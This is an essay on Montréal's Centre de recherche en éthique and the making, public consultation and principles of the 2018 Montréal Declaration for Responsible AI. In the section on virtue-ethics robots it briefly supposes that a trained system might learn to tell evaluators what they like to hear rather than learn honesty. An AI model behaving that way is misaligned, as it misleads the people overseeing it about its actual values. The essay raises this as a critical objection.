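# Montréal's Centre de recherche en éthique and the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI

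## The Centre de recherche en éthique and its work on AI

The *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Montréal Declaration Responsible AI, 2018) sets out ten ethical principles for the design and use of artificial intelligence (AI). Université de Montréal and the Fonds de recherche du Québec launched the work at a forum in November 2017. A team of academics wrote a first draft, more than 500 people took part in workshops on it, and the final text came out in December 2018. Its stated aims are an ethical framework for AI, a digital transition that benefits everyone, and a forum for national and international discussion. It has no legal force. Its writers addressed it to any person, company or public authority involved in AI development, and they expected to revise it as the technology changed.

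The Centre de recherche en éthique (CRÉ) is an interuniversity ethics centre at Université de Montréal, a French-language public university. The centre took part in the Declaration through its members, some of whom contributed substantially, but it did not launch the Declaration and does not own it. The Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's public research funder, has a mission to support research and train new researchers, according to its *Rapport annuel de gestion 2024-2025* (2026). Mila is a machine-learning institute that Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, started in Montréal in 1993. IVADO is a Montréal consortium for AI research, training and transfer to industry.

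### From CRÉUM to CRÉ

The centre began as the Centre de recherche en éthique de l'Université de Montréal, or CRÉUM. According to the Trudeau Foundation, its founding director was the political philosopher Daniel Weinstock, who as a student had learned from the philosopher Charles Taylor that abstract political theory could have real-world consequences. McGill University, where Weinstock later taught, says he ran the centre for many years.

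The centre's journal, *Les ateliers de l'éthique / The Ethics Forum*, has a similar outlook. The CRÉUM published the first issue in spring 2006, then brought the journal out twice a year until 2008 and three times a year from 2009, according to a library record at the Austrian Academy of Sciences (OeAW, *Les ateliers de l'éthique*). Williams-Jones (2007) collected work by junior bioethicists for one early issue, on subjects such as gene therapy and prenatal genetic testing. In the introduction, Williams-Jones recalled how philosophers and lawyers had gone into hospitals and laboratories to learn how medicine worked, while clinicians came to the university to learn philosophy and law. The team that wrote the Declaration ten years later had a roughly similar mix of disciplines, with computer scientists in place of the doctors.

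The old name still appears in the copyright line of *Liminaire* (2012), the front matter of a journal issue. By 2018 the name was Centre de recherche en éthique. The journal's staff also spread out across more institutions. In 2007, 14 of the 19 members of its editorial committee gave the CRÉUM as their affiliation. Its five current subject-area editors work at McGill (two of them), Université Laval, Université catholique de Lille and Collège Lionel-Groulx, according to the page for *Les ateliers de l'éthique The Ethics Forum* on Érudit, Québec's platform for scholarly journals. The comparison is loose because the two groups have different jobs, but it is consistent with a centre that had expanded beyond one university. The journal is bilingual and free to read, and at least two anonymous reviewers assess each article.

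Christine Tappolet, a philosopher at Université de Montréal, directed the CRÉ when the Declaration came out. Ryoa Chung, who also edits the journal with Kristin Voigt of McGill, was co-director in April 2024. Valéry Giroux was associate director in December 2025, when the centre invited applications from visiting researchers for 2026–27. That call, *Fellowship for visiting researchers* (Giroux 2025), gives the centre's mission as contributing to research and graduate training in all fields of ethics. It lists five research axes: meta-ethics and moral psychology; animals and the environment; the ethics of politics; the ethics of economics; and the ethics of health.

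AI has no axis of its own. The call treats the ethics of AI as a theme that cuts across the axes, like feminist ethics or anti-racism and decolonization. The centre's AI work comes from people based in other parts of the centre. Dominic Martin, a management professor at Université du Québec à Montréal, co-directs the ethics and economics axis and also belongs to Obvia, Québec's observatory on the societal impacts of AI. The CRÉ and Obvia have run joint talks, including one by the data scientist Véronique Tremblay on algorithmic fairness and one by Dave Anctil on why researchers should evaluate the growing capacity of large models to act as agents. The visiting posts for 2026–27 come with an office and some travel money but no salary. The centre's AI activity looks steady but modest in scale.

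Much of the centre's funding is public. In April 2024 Chung was listed as co-director of the CRÉ on a draft letter from the heads of research centres that depend on the Fonds de recherche du Québec – Société et culture, then one of three provincial funds. Duchesneau, Leydet and colleagues (2024) used the letter to ask for a new consultation on the future of research funding in Québec. The province merged the three funds on 1 June 2024, according to a notice from the Fonds de recherche du Québec. Since 2019 the society and culture fund has also financed GRÉEA, a research group on environmental and animal ethics with ties to the CRÉ. The CRÉ's members therefore helped write the Montréal Declaration, which their funder had co-launched. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a research community of this size, but they are a reason to give weight to outside assessments.

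### Who wrote the Declaration

Counting names gives an estimate of the size of the centre's contribution. *Démarche et méthodologie* (Dilhac and Abrassart, 2018), the part of the project's report that covers its method, lists the ten people on the forum's scientific committee and the nine who wrote the preliminary version, the draft that closed the forum on 3 November 2017. The final text credits eighteen people. A person with several posts counts in several columns here.

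| Group | Members | With the CRÉ | With IVADO | With Mila |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific committee of the forum | 10 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Authors of the preliminary version | 9 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| People credited in the final text | 18 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Three of the first nine authors were CRÉ members, namely Marc-Antoine Dilhac, Martin Gibert and Tappolet. All nine stayed on for the final text, which had eighteen authors, including a fourth CRÉ member, Christophe Abrassart, a professor of design at Université de Montréal. IVADO was about as well represented, and Gibert belonged to both organizations.

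Two of these people, Dilhac and Abrassart, were the scientific co-directors of the public consultation and wrote the account of its method. Dilhac also started the consultation process in 2017 and chaired the Declaration's scientific committee, according to *Marc-Antoine Dilhac*, a profile from Mila, his later institute. He specialises in theories of democracy and social justice, which may help explain why the project put so much effort into public deliberation. At the time he directed the CRÉ's ethics and politics axis and held the Canada Research Chair in Public Ethics and Political Theory (2014–2019). He then held a chair in AI ethics from CIFAR, a Canadian research institute (2019–2024), and in 2019 he founded Algora Lab, a research group on AI ethics and governance.

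The other people named worked in a fairly wide range of fields. Four of the eighteen were professors of computer science (Bengio, Sébastien Gambs, François Laviolette and Joëlle Pineau), and two were professors of law (Vincent Gautrais and Catherine Régis). Others worked in public health, library science and applied ethics. But half of the group had a post or a doctoral place at Université de Montréal, and only the philosopher Peter Railton, of the University of Michigan, came from outside Québec.

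Pineau was the only one with a post at a technology company. Montréal Declaration Responsible AI lists her as a McGill professor and director of Facebook's AI lab in Montréal. The report on method, which lists the preliminary version's authors, gives only her McGill and Mila affiliations. One person in eighteen could hardly have determined the text's content, and the final credits disclose her Facebook post. IVADO is probably also relevant to concerns about industry influence, since transfer to industry is part of its purpose and three of the authors had posts there.

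### Martin Gibert on robots that learn from good examples

Gibert was an ethics counsellor at IVADO and a researcher at the CRÉ in 2018. His book *Faire la morale aux robots* (2020) and his article "The Case for Virtuous Robots" (2023) deal with machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that act acceptably when something of moral importance is at stake. Gibert could agree with Dilhac and Abrassart's view that AI cannot yet reflect on the ends of social life, because machine ethics does not require a machine that can. For example, a driverless car that cannot avoid hitting someone will still do one thing or another, so its designers have to decide beforehand how it will choose.

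One option is to program the car as a utilitarian. It would estimate how each possible action affects everyone's well-being and pick the action with the best total. This would require forecasts and measurements that nobody can reliably supply, and the car would sacrifice its own passenger whenever doing so gave the best total. Another option is deontology, the view that some duties and prohibitions hold whatever the consequences. A deontological car would follow rules, but rules conflict, and programmers cannot write down every exception in advance. Philosophers have argued over the two theories for more than two centuries, so a manufacturer that builds one of them into a product imposes it on many people who reject it.

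Gibert prefers a third tradition, virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle. On this view, the right action is the one a virtuous person would take in the circumstances. People learn to recognise it mostly from examples, without a formula. This suits supervised learning, a form of machine learning in which a system receives many cases with the right answer attached and learns to predict the answer in new ones, without anyone having to write down what makes the answers right. In outline, designers would choose moral exemplars (people widely recognised as good), collect what these people do or would recommend in many situations, train the system on this material, and test it on situations it has not met.

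Gibert's proposal requires someone to choose the exemplars, and a pacifist and a general would choose different ones. Utilitarian and deontological approaches face the same difficulty, because someone has to choose the measure of well-being or the list of duties. But people who disagree about moral theory often agree that a given person behaved well.

A more serious objection is that the machine may learn the wrong rule, since any finite set of examples is compatible with many rules. A system might match the exemplars in every training case because it has learned something like honesty or because it has learned what its evaluators like to hear, and the difference will show only in situations the examples did not cover. People cannot read a trained network and object to it before the machine acts, as they can with a written rule. The network's choices also come without reasons, whereas a virtuous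 person can usually say why she acted. More testing reduces the risk without removing it, so the case for virtuous robots depends in part on whether anyone can obtain reasons from systems that learn.

### Jocelyn Maclure on explanation and public reason

Jocelyn Maclure has written on this difficulty. He was not among the nine people who wrote the preliminary version. The credits of the final text list him as a professor of philosophy at Université Laval and president of Québec's Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie, and do not place him at the CRÉ. His argument therefore comes from the Declaration's team and, on this evidence, is not the centre's own work.

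Maclure's "AI, Explainability and Public Reason" (2021) starts from the fact that machine-learning systems are often opaque, in that even their developers may be unable to say why a given input led to a given output. Maclure then draws on the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason, which holds that because citizens of a free society disagree about religion and the good life, those who exercise power over them owe them reasons that people with different convictions could accept. He applies this idea to automated decisions that affect a person's well-being, rights or opportunities, such as whether to grant a loan or a social benefit. He concludes that the law should require any organisation that automates such decisions to show that it can explain and justify them.

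Critics of demands like this reply that people are opaque too. They have biases they do not notice, and they invent plausible reasons after the fact. In "Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making" (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argued that asking more of algorithms than of human decision-makers may be a double standard.

Maclure accepts that human minds are opaque but rejects the comparison between a single brain and a single neural network, because important human decisions rarely come from a single brain. A judge hears both sides and writes a judgment, which a higher court can overturn. A public official applies published criteria and may have to defend the result to an ombudsman or the press. Such institutions make fallible people give reasons and expose those reasons to criticism. Replacing the official with an algorithm that does not take over these duties removes a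 safeguard, however opaque the official's mind was. More interpretable algorithms are therefore only one remedy. An organisation could instead leave the model as it is and have a person with real authority examine the case, give reasons and hear appeals.

Maclure's position seems most open to attack at this last step. If reasons from an institution are enough, a company could let an opaque model decide and pay someone to write a fluent justification afterwards. The applicant would receive reasons that had nothing to do with the refusal. Maclure can answer that public reasons are useful even when they do not describe how the decision was first made, because others can check them against the facts and hold the institution to them in the next case. This answer works only if reviewers can overturn the model's decisions and sometimes do, because the duty to explain becomes a formality when staff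 approve nearly all of them.

The Declaration contains a requirement close to Maclure's, although its credits do not attribute individual clauses to anyone. When an AI system's decision affects someone's life, quality of life or reputation, the justification should take the form "we would demand of a human making the same kind of decision".

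## Consulting the public on a draft declaration, 2017–2018

On 10 March 2018, a group in a Montréal public library discussed a story about AI in recruitment. Its members wanted to know the data and variables behind each decision and to get an explanation "in natural language". The project team, publishing as Déclaration de Montréal (2018), recorded the request in an interim report that June. The final text contains such a requirement, but this does not establish that the group's request led to it. That depends on what the drafters had already written, how the workshops ran and who came to them.

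### From the forum to the final text

The forum took place on 2 and 3 November 2017 at the Palais des congrès, Montréal's convention centre. Researchers from computer science, the humanities and the social sciences discussed the social effects of AI, a subject in which the organisers also hoped to interest politicians and companies. At the close, the organisers presented the preliminary version of the declaration, which had seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. Dilhac and Abrassart explain that a principle turns a value into an instruction, such as to increase well-being or to respect autonomy.

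The organisers called the next stage co-construction, meaning that citizens, experts and interested organisations would discuss the draft together. It began on 16 February 2018 with about thirty students at a winter school, according to the organisers' list of events, *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)*. The first citizen café, a discussion session open to everyone, followed in a library on 3 March. Day-long meetings took place in Montréal on 13 March and in Québec City on 6 April. The team published its interim results on 14 June and held four more meetings in September and October, including one in Paris and one with about 50 trade union officials and staff. Committees of researchers and professionals analysed the proposals and turned them into recommendations. The team launched the final text on 4 December 2018.

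Dilhac and Abrassart give the number of workshops as "more than 10" in one place and "about fifteen" in another, probably because they were counting different things. The Montréal Declaration's list has eight library cafés and three large meetings (in Montréal, Québec City and Paris), which makes eleven. It has fourteen meetings of all kinds between February and April, including the winter school, two university classes and a discussion at a Haitian community centre. The autumn meetings bring the total to eighteen.

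### Why the organisers began with a draft

The Montréal team started the consultation from the preliminary version rather than from an open question about what mattered to people. Dilhac and Abrassart write that the draft's only purpose was to get public participation going, and that its authors kept it simple and uncontroversial so that the public could interpret and complete it. Because the draft proposed a provisional set of principles, the workshops could spend their time on how ethical problems might arise in schools, hospitals or courts, and on what to do about them. This was a reasonable choice for three-hour meetings, in which strangers would have struggled to both agree on a list of values and apply it.

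The organisers also considered two common objections to public consultation, that the public knows too little about technical matters and that demagogues can exploit its prejudices. In response, they set four conditions for a good discussion: groups should be diverse, participants should receive reliable information beforehand, biased reasoning should be counteracted, and many small groups should repeat the exercise. A short draft helped meet the second condition by giving everyone the same text to start from.

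But a draft also shapes discussion. Participants received a booklet with the seven principles, a glossary and examples of possible recommendations. They sorted their concerns under the draft's headings, which the team later used to count priorities. In the first round, 29 of 45 tables gave priority to an issue of responsibility, 26 to autonomy, 25 to privacy, 23 to well-being, 21 each to knowledge and justice, and 16 to democracy. These figures indicate how people ranked issues within categories the drafters had chosen, so they cannot show that the public would have chosen the same ones.

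The draft also assumed that AI development would continue and that the task was to guide it. Some participants objected and asked whether an ethical framework for AI amounted to endorsing it. Dilhac and Abrassart reply that criticism alone will not stop innovation or change its course. Their reply is somewhat persuasive, but it doesn't settle whether people could have chosen to do without AI in particular areas.

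The steering left participants room to depart from the draft. A table could propose an addition to the Declaration when an issue matched none of the principles. Some groups went well beyond the draft. A table at the winter school proposed nationalising AI and making computer scientists civil servants, according to Déclaration de Montréal, and participants elsewhere suggested legal measures that included a moratorium.

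### How the workshops ran

The method came from a design laboratory at Université de Montréal that Abrassart co-directed. Its main tool was the scenario, a short story set in 2025 and meant to prompt debate. A team of nine, including Dilhac, Abrassart and Gibert, wrote the scenarios and chose 2025 because they expected AI to spread quickly through society in the 2020s. Participants discussed eighteen scenarios between February and May. The team published five in full, each combining a problem in one sector, a person affected by it, an AI technique and some ethical issues. In one of them, a man named Olivier has 126 "digital twins", people whose health profiles resemble his. He learns that one of them has depression, and a government algorithm advises him to seek preventive treatment and work less.

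At a typical citizen café, participants heard a half-hour introduction to AI and its ethics and then split into groups of six to ten, each with a facilitator and a scenario. In an ordinary "world café", people change tables at intervals. Here they stayed at one table so that they could discuss one case in depth. The work had three steps:

1. Participants wrote down ethical issues for 2025 on sticky notes, discussed them, and voted with coloured dots for the most important ones. Each table ended up with two or three priorities.
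2. The group worked back from 2025 to the present and proposed measures for 2018–2020, such as a law, a training programme or a new public body.
3. The group wrote the front page of an imaginary newspaper from 2020, with a headline and a first paragraph announcing one initiative.

Writing the front page made participants think about who would carry out a measure and how long it would take. The day-long meetings followed much the same order, with issues in the morning and recommendations in the afternoon, but included more experts and organisations. At one table on the future of work in Montréal, nearly ten researchers and other specialists sat with one citizen who had already attended a library session. The group's front page announced a new government committee and a 2 billion fund, financed by AI's productivity gains, to help people retrain and adapt.

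### Eight citizens and a self-driving car

Dilhac and Abrassart describe one citizen table in detail. Eight people with an interest in new technology, who also cycled and walked with their families, met for three hours in a Montréal library. The meeting was probably at the Mordecai-Richler library on 10 March, since Déclaration de Montréal attributes one of the group's proposals to a table there on that date.

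In their scenario, self-driving cars travel at 50 km/h in their own lanes behind safety barriers and at 25 km/h elsewhere. Cyclists and pedestrians feel that the cars have taken over public space, so they disrupt the lanes, knowing that the cars have an "altruistic" setting that protects people outside the car even at the passenger's expense. In the full version, a man secretly changes his wife's car to a "selfish" setting out of love for her, and the car badly injures a protester who jumps in front of it.

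The participants' sticky notes asked whether people would become too dependent on the cars, whether anyone could trace all their journeys, who would be responsible for an accident, and whether only well-off people would enjoy smooth traffic. One note raised the possibility of hacking whole fleets. The draft had no principle of security, so the group proposed one. After about 45 minutes of discussion the dots went mainly to three concerns:

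- A centralised system keeps traffic flowing but is easy to hack.
- The cars' settings could differ by social class, with worse service on routes through poor neighbourhoods.
- People could lose spontaneity and freedom of movement while the system tracks where they go.

The group then made six proposals, of which Dilhac and Abrassart report three: training in "collective vigilance", on the model of a driving licence; a committee of interested parties, with real power to decide, to deal with accidents and injustices; and a review of the city's development plan during the transition. On the front page, dated 13 March 2020, Québec's public libraries open their first workshop in "autonomous mobility literacy". Its programme includes lessons on the rules for self-driving cars, how cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians can share the street, how to choose the algorithms' settings, and how to join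 the city's decision-making committee, as well as test drives.

Training began as one of six proposals and became the headline. The committee remained mainly as a topic in the course, and the review of the development plan was left out. This is partly a result of the format, since a front page needs a single story. The setting may also have contributed. The group was meeting in a library, and the organisers already believed that libraries would have a key role in the responsible use of AI.

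Dilhac and Abrassart present the table's priorities as original. They contrast them with MIT's Moral Machine, an online experiment that asks people whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. They had deliberately avoided that framing because it narrows the debate. But the team's outline of its own scenario gives justice in the sharing of public space as the example of an ethical issue, so it is not surprising that the participants talked about justice. The worry about settings that vary by social class and the proposed principle of security look more like the group's own contributions. The organisers also picked this table as an illustration, and an average table may have produced less.

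### The appeal to Condorcet

Dilhac and Abrassart defend the participation of non-experts with the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician of the French Revolution. The theorem concerns a group that votes on a question with two answers, one of them correct. Suppose each of three voters is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.6 this gives 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. The majority of a larger group is more likely to be right if *p* is above one half, and less likely if it is below.

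| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.753 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.247 |

The theorem therefore favours consultation only when participants are more likely than not to be right. Dilhac and Abrassart accept this, and argue that nobody can ensure it in a very large group, but that guided discussion with good information raises people's competence. They concede that discussion breaks Condorcet's other condition, that voters do not influence one another. Their solution is to keep each group small and hold many sessions.

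The argument is strongest if each table is treated as one voter. If 45 independent tables were each right with probability 0.6, their majority would be right with probability of about 0.91. But the tables were not independent, because they shared a draft, an introduction and a set of scenarios, and a mistake in any of these could mislead many tables at once. They also did not all vote on the same question. Twelve tables discussed health, eleven the smart city and connected objects, nine education, eight justice and policing, and five work.

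It is also doubtful that questions about values have a correct answer in the theorem's sense. Some questions at the car table did, such as whether a central traffic system is easier to hack, but the question of whether smooth traffic is worth a loss of spontaneity may not. Dilhac and Abrassart themselves write that such choices favour some moral interests over others, and that people in a democracy hold different values. A philosopher who believes in moral truth could still apply the theorem, but would need a way to tell whether participants were more often right than wrong.

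The claim that guided discussion raises competence is plausible for facts about AI, but the organisers do not support it with a test of participants before and after the sessions. They also acknowledge that discussion can make a group more extreme. A group that starts out wary of AI may end up hostile to it. The organisers tried to prevent this with mixed groups, moderators and unexpected events in the scenarios. They also asked ethicists to point out arguments "known to be wrong or biased", which helps when the error is factual but is riskier when the dispute is about values.

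Their simpler argument, which requires no theorem, seems stronger. AI affects everyone, so everyone should have a say in its direction, and people with different lives notice different problems.

### Who took part

The organisers counted more than 500 participants, including experts and representatives of organisations as well as citizens. Déclaration de Montréal gave this figure in June for the first round, and the December report repeats it for the whole process, so it probably leaves out the autumn meetings. Both reports give the same gender figures, which cover only 227 people, split 122 to 105. These are most likely the people who filled in a form, since the charts on education and occupation refer to "respondents". If so, the published profile covers fewer than half of the people the organisers counted.

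That group had nearly equal numbers of men and women. Dilhac and Abrassart write that a large majority had post-secondary education and were aged 19 to 34. Recruitment may explain some of this, since universities and research centres drew on their own networks, and partners advertised on social media and their websites. The libraries' local efforts worked best for recruiting the general public.

The discussion at the Maison d'Haïti on 25 April suggests that a different mix of people can raise new concerns. Two philosophy students had organised a series of shorter and freer sessions outside the libraries, and this one brought together secondary-school pupils and retired people from the Saint-Michel district. They discussed a scenario about a smart refrigerator and worried that a machine might take away the "touch of love" in cooking, which they saw as a way of caring for people. Dilhac and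 Abrassart note that this concern had not come up in the other consultations on the same scenario.

People could also contribute in writing through an online survey, which had 35 questions, five for each value in the draft, and drew 83 respondents, 17 of them English-speaking. Gibert (2018) notes in *Rapport de la coconstruction en ligne et des mémoires reçus* that several knew a good deal about AI. A very large majority said that an autonomous weapon should not be allowed to kill a human being. Opinions were much less settled on whether anyone should build AI that can feel well-being. On informed consent, several respondents pointed out that nobody reads the terms they accept online. Because the respondents were few and self-selected, the survey is more useful as a source of arguments than as a measure of public opinion.

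By June, the team had also received fifteen written briefs from individuals and from bodies such as Québec's order of engineers, its technology industry association and its privacy regulator. One contributor proposed "loyal" AI that would serve only its owner. Ariane Quintal, Matthew Sample and Eric Racine warned that the Declaration could become technocratic rather than truly democratic. The team published the briefs, including this criticism, on its website.

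### From seven principles to ten

In the interim report, the team named five possible new principles drawn from the workshops. Four of them appear as separate principles in the final text.

| Possible principle, June 2018 | Concern at the tables | Separate principle in December? |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Energy and space for storing data | Yes |
| Diversity | Discrimination and the standardisation of people | Yes, with inclusion |
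| Equity | Access to AI's benefits, and inequality | Yes |
| Prudence | Unreliable systems, hacking and blind trust | Yes |
| Transparency | Understanding and checking an algorithm's decision | No |

The principles of diversity and equity both came from the draft's principle of justice. Participants had used "justice" to refer to two concerns, biased algorithms and the unequal sharing of AI's benefits. All five tables on work prioritized justice, and their comments covered both concerns. Splitting the principle was therefore a fairly direct response to the discussions. The principle of prudence addressed concerns about trust and reliability that participants regularly raised, including the car table's concern about security.

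Knowledge is no longer a separate principle. Solidarity is a new one, although it was not among the five suggestions in June. Gibert's headings link solidarity, equity and diversity to the old principle of justice, and knowledge to prudence and "publicity". Transparency is not a separate principle either, but the text still includes the requirement to explain important decisions.

There is less evidence for the environmental principle. Déclaration de Montréal quotes a participant who complained that people forget how much energy data storage uses, and the team planned to return to the subject in the autumn. None of the listed autumn events has the environment in its title, although participants may have discussed it. The report counts tables for each of the seven original principles but not for the proposed new ones. The team chose the new principles because they seemed particularly relevant,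 which left its analysts considerable discretion.

The team's summaries can also make agreement look wider than it was. In June it wrote that all the tables agreed on three kinds of solution: legal measures, training for everyone, and independent bodies to oversee AI. By its own count, a majority of the 45 tables proposed each one, with 34 proposing legal measures, 29 training and 26 independent bodies.

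Dilhac and Abrassart write that the Declaration draws on the survey, written reports and expert round tables as well as the workshops, and is not a simple record of what people said in them. They say that choosing the final principles meant covering the main issues, balancing values and keeping the text coherent, and that no formula exists for doing this. Four of the nine people who wrote the preliminary version (Dilhac, Gibert, Guillaume Chicoisne and Pascale Lehoux) also appear on the published list of workshop participants. The organisers wanted experts to take part as citizens, partly to reduce the authority that their knowledge gave them, but this may sometimes have increased that authority instead.

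Participants probably deserve credit for the division of the justice principle and for much of the emphasis on prudence, because both appear in their recorded comments before they appear in the revised text. But the drafters selected and worded the changes themselves, and might have made some of them without any workshops. They already knew the other AI ethics statements of the time, such as the 23 principles from a 2017 conference at Asilomar, California.

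## Writing and applying the ten principles

The final text consists of 62 short clauses under ten principles. Most of them concern an "artificial intelligence system" (AIS). The glossary defines an AIS as any computing system that uses AI algorithms, whether software, a connected object or a robot, so the term covers both film recommenders and armed drones.

| No. | Principle | Main requirement |
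|---|---|---|
| 1 | Well-being | AIS must help the well-being of all sentient beings to grow |
| 2 | Respect for autonomy | AIS must respect people's autonomy and aim to give them more control over their lives |
| 3 | Privacy and intimacy | AIS and data-collection systems must not intrude on private life |
| 4 | Solidarity | AIS must be compatible with bonds between people and generations |
| 5 | Democratic participation | People must be able to understand, debate and control AIS |
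| 6 | Equity | AIS must contribute to a just and equitable society |
| 7 | Diversity and inclusion | AIS must not reduce social and cultural diversity or people's choice of lifestyle |
| 8 | Prudence | Everyone involved in AI development must anticipate harm and act to avoid it |
| 9 | Responsibility | AIS must not lessen human responsibility for decisions |
| 10 | Sustainable development | AIS must be compatible with strong environmental sustainability |

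### Rules for reading the list

The drafters did not rank the principles, but readers may give one more weight than another in particular circumstances. One principle generally stops applying where the field of another begins. Readers may interpret the principles in different ways, as long as the interpretation is coherent. Dilhac and Abrassart rejected a fixed ranking because it would favour some values at the expense of others, such as security over liberty. They did not expect conflicts between values to have a single or final solution.

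These rules leave most of the difficult judgments to whoever applies the text. Suppose a police force wants to use facial recognition to find missing children. Well-being counts in favour, while privacy and autonomy count against. An official would have to decide how much weight to give each principle, and another official could follow the same rules in good faith and reach the opposite decision. Courts balance constitutional rights in a similar way, but they have precedents and appeals to keep their decisions consistent. The Declaration has no precedents and no body to settle disputes.

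At an organisation's request, researchers at Obvia later wrote a practical aid, *Ethical reflection guide on AIS* (Marchildon, Jacob and Marcoux, 2021). It turns the ten principles into 41 questions for teams that design or manage AI systems. One question is whether users can change or delete their personal data without the team's help. The team answers on a scale from "a lot" to "no" and suggests improvements. The guide should help teams notice problems they would otherwise miss, but none of its questions deals with what to do when two principles conflict.

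### Melody, a medical chatbot

Dilhac and Abrassart's main example is Melody, a chatbot that diagnoses users by phone from the symptoms they describe. They use it to show that the principles provide a vocabulary for identifying ethical problems, but they do not work through the case clause by clause. According to Digital Watch's *Medical chatbots spark powerful debate over serious health risks and benefits*, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic are now introducing similar features that answer medical questions using personal data.

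In medical ethics, autonomy already means that patients should make free and informed decisions. Melody could list every possible diagnosis, but Dilhac and Abrassart point out that it cannot make sure the user understands them or knows how urgent treatment is. A doctor can notice that a patient looks confused and explain again. The principle therefore gives Melody's designers a reason to do more than display correct information, for example by having users repeat the advice in their own words, though it does not specify how much checking is enough.

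The text is more definite on privacy. Clause 3.6 gives people extensive control over their data and forbids companies from making them give up that control to use a service. Melody may ask about symptoms, but its owner could not offer free diagnoses in exchange for an unlimited right to sell the answers. Dilhac and Abrassart also describe a harder case, in which an application uses medical data without consent and cures serious illnesses more effectively as a result. Well-being then conflicts with privacy, and they leave the choice to society as a whole. Clause 3.7 partly resolves the conflict by allowing people to donate their data to research.

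Justifiability requires Melody to give the main factors behind a diagnosis in language the user understands. For example, it could explain that a fever and a stiff neck suggested meningitis. The glossary adds that the reasons must be non-trivial and "motivate" the decision. This seems to exclude a fluent explanation whose reasons had no part in producing the diagnosis. Such explanations were also the weak point in Maclure's argument. A user can't tell whether the reasons given actually produced the diagnosis, so somebody else would have to test this.

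Responsibility is the most difficult of the four. Under clause 9.2, a human must make the final decision when it affects a person's life or quality of life. But Melody may operate without a doctor, leaving the patient as the only human present. If the patient's choice to stay at home counts as the final decision, responsibility falls on the person who knows least. If a clinician has to decide, Melody loses much of its value in places with few doctors. The English text allows an exception when time or circumstances do not permit a human decision. The French text, Déclaration de Montréal (2018), has no such exception, but it uses "should" rather than "must".

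Even if Melody were perfectly accurate, it would raise a question about solidarity. Under clause 4.3, AI should not replace people in work that requires good human relationships, and Dilhac and Abrassart ask whether society should spend the money on training doctors instead. The principles help frame this question, but answering it also requires facts about costs, waiting times and patient outcomes.

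### Blame when a reliable system does harm

Suppose Melody mistakes a heart attack for indigestion and the user dies. Dilhac and Abrassart ask whether the developer, the company that profits or the body that certified the product would be at fault. Under clause 9.5, which partly answers the question, it is "not reasonable to place blame" on those involved in a system's development or use if the system has proved reliable and people used it as intended.

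There is a good argument for this clause. People generally deserve blame for harm they could and should have prevented, and even a doctor who follows good practice will lose some patients. If every bad outcome brought blame, companies might withhold systems that would save lives overall.

The word "reliable" causes the difficulty. The glossary defines reliability as a probability of success between 51% and 100%, which it equates with doing better than chance. At 51%, Melody could make 490 wrong diagnoses in 1,000 and still count as reliable. The 51% threshold also doesn't correspond to chance in diagnosis, because a random choice among twenty equally likely illnesses would be right only 5% of the time. Nor does a single success rate distinguish between kinds of error. If 10 users in 1,000 have a dangerous condition, a chatbot that tells everyone they are healthy will be right 990 times and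 miss all 10 dangerous cases.

Clause 8.3 makes such a lenient reading hard to defend. It requires systems to meet strict standards of reliability, security and integrity before they reach the market, and to undergo tests that public authorities can examine. Since the principles limit one another, the best reading is that clause 9.5 protects people only when their system has met those standards. This rules out the 51% chatbot in practice, but the text gives no figure for "strict" and does not specify who should set one.

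Medical-device law is more specific. *Chatbots in medicine*, an article by Nehme and colleagues, explains that chatbots may not count as medical devices if they only provide information, but others can be placed as high as Class III, the high-risk class. Law for Health and Life's *Regulatory gaps in AI-powered medical chatbots* (2025) describes Hannah van Kolfschooten's commentary on that article, which draws attention to the growing reliance on general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT in medicine. These systems also make clause 9.5 harder to apply, because a company can say it never intended its product to diagnose anyone.

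The French wording differs on this point, referring to "usage normal" (normal use) where the English has "used as intended". If millions of people ask a general chatbot about their symptoms, that is arguably normal use, whatever the company intended. The French text also says there is no *faute* (fault), which is the usual basis for liability in Québec civil law. This suggests a narrower claim than the English "blame", namely that nobody was negligent, though someone might still owe the family compensation. Neither version mentions compensation, but clause 4.6, on sharing risks more widely, would support a common fund for victims.

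Even with these corrections, clause 9.5 seems too lenient on developers. A company might know a cheap way to cut serious errors from 10% to 2% and decide not to use it. Its product could pass every test and still cause deaths that the company should answer for. Because clause 9.1 allows only humans to be held responsible, clause 9.5 can also leave a victim with nobody to hold responsible. The Obvia guide has no question based on clause 9.5. Marchildon and colleagues instead ask teams whether humans take responsibility for the system's decisions and whether the team can trace its components if legal action follows. These questions are probably more useful to someone who has suffered harm.

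### Prudence and unlikely disasters

Principle 8 requires everyone involved in AI development to anticipate harmful consequences "as far as possible" and take appropriate measures. Its clauses cover beneficial technology that people can also use for harm, testing before sale, data protection and the public sharing of errors. Under the English text of clause 8.2, it is prudent to restrict access to algorithms when misuse endangers public health or safety and is highly probable.

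Consider two algorithms that their developers could release. Misuse of the first has a 60% chance of killing 10 people, and misuse of the second has a 1% chance of killing a million. Multiplying probability by deaths gives the expected loss:

| Algorithm | Chance of disaster | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Covered by clause 8.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| Second | 1% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | No |

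The second algorithm is far more dangerous on this measure, but clause 8.2 doesn't cover it. The general duty to anticipate harm may still apply, since a responsible developer would hardly ignore a 1% chance of a million deaths, but the drafters gave specific advice only for the probable case. The Asilomar principles are clearer because they call for efforts against catastrophic risks "commensurate with their expected impact".

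A rule without a threshold of high probability could justify a great deal of secrecy, because someone can imagine a remote route to disaster for almost any research, and small probabilities are hard to estimate. A better rule would lower the required probability as the possible harm increases. Developers would still have to estimate both, but a rough estimate is enough when the expected losses differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

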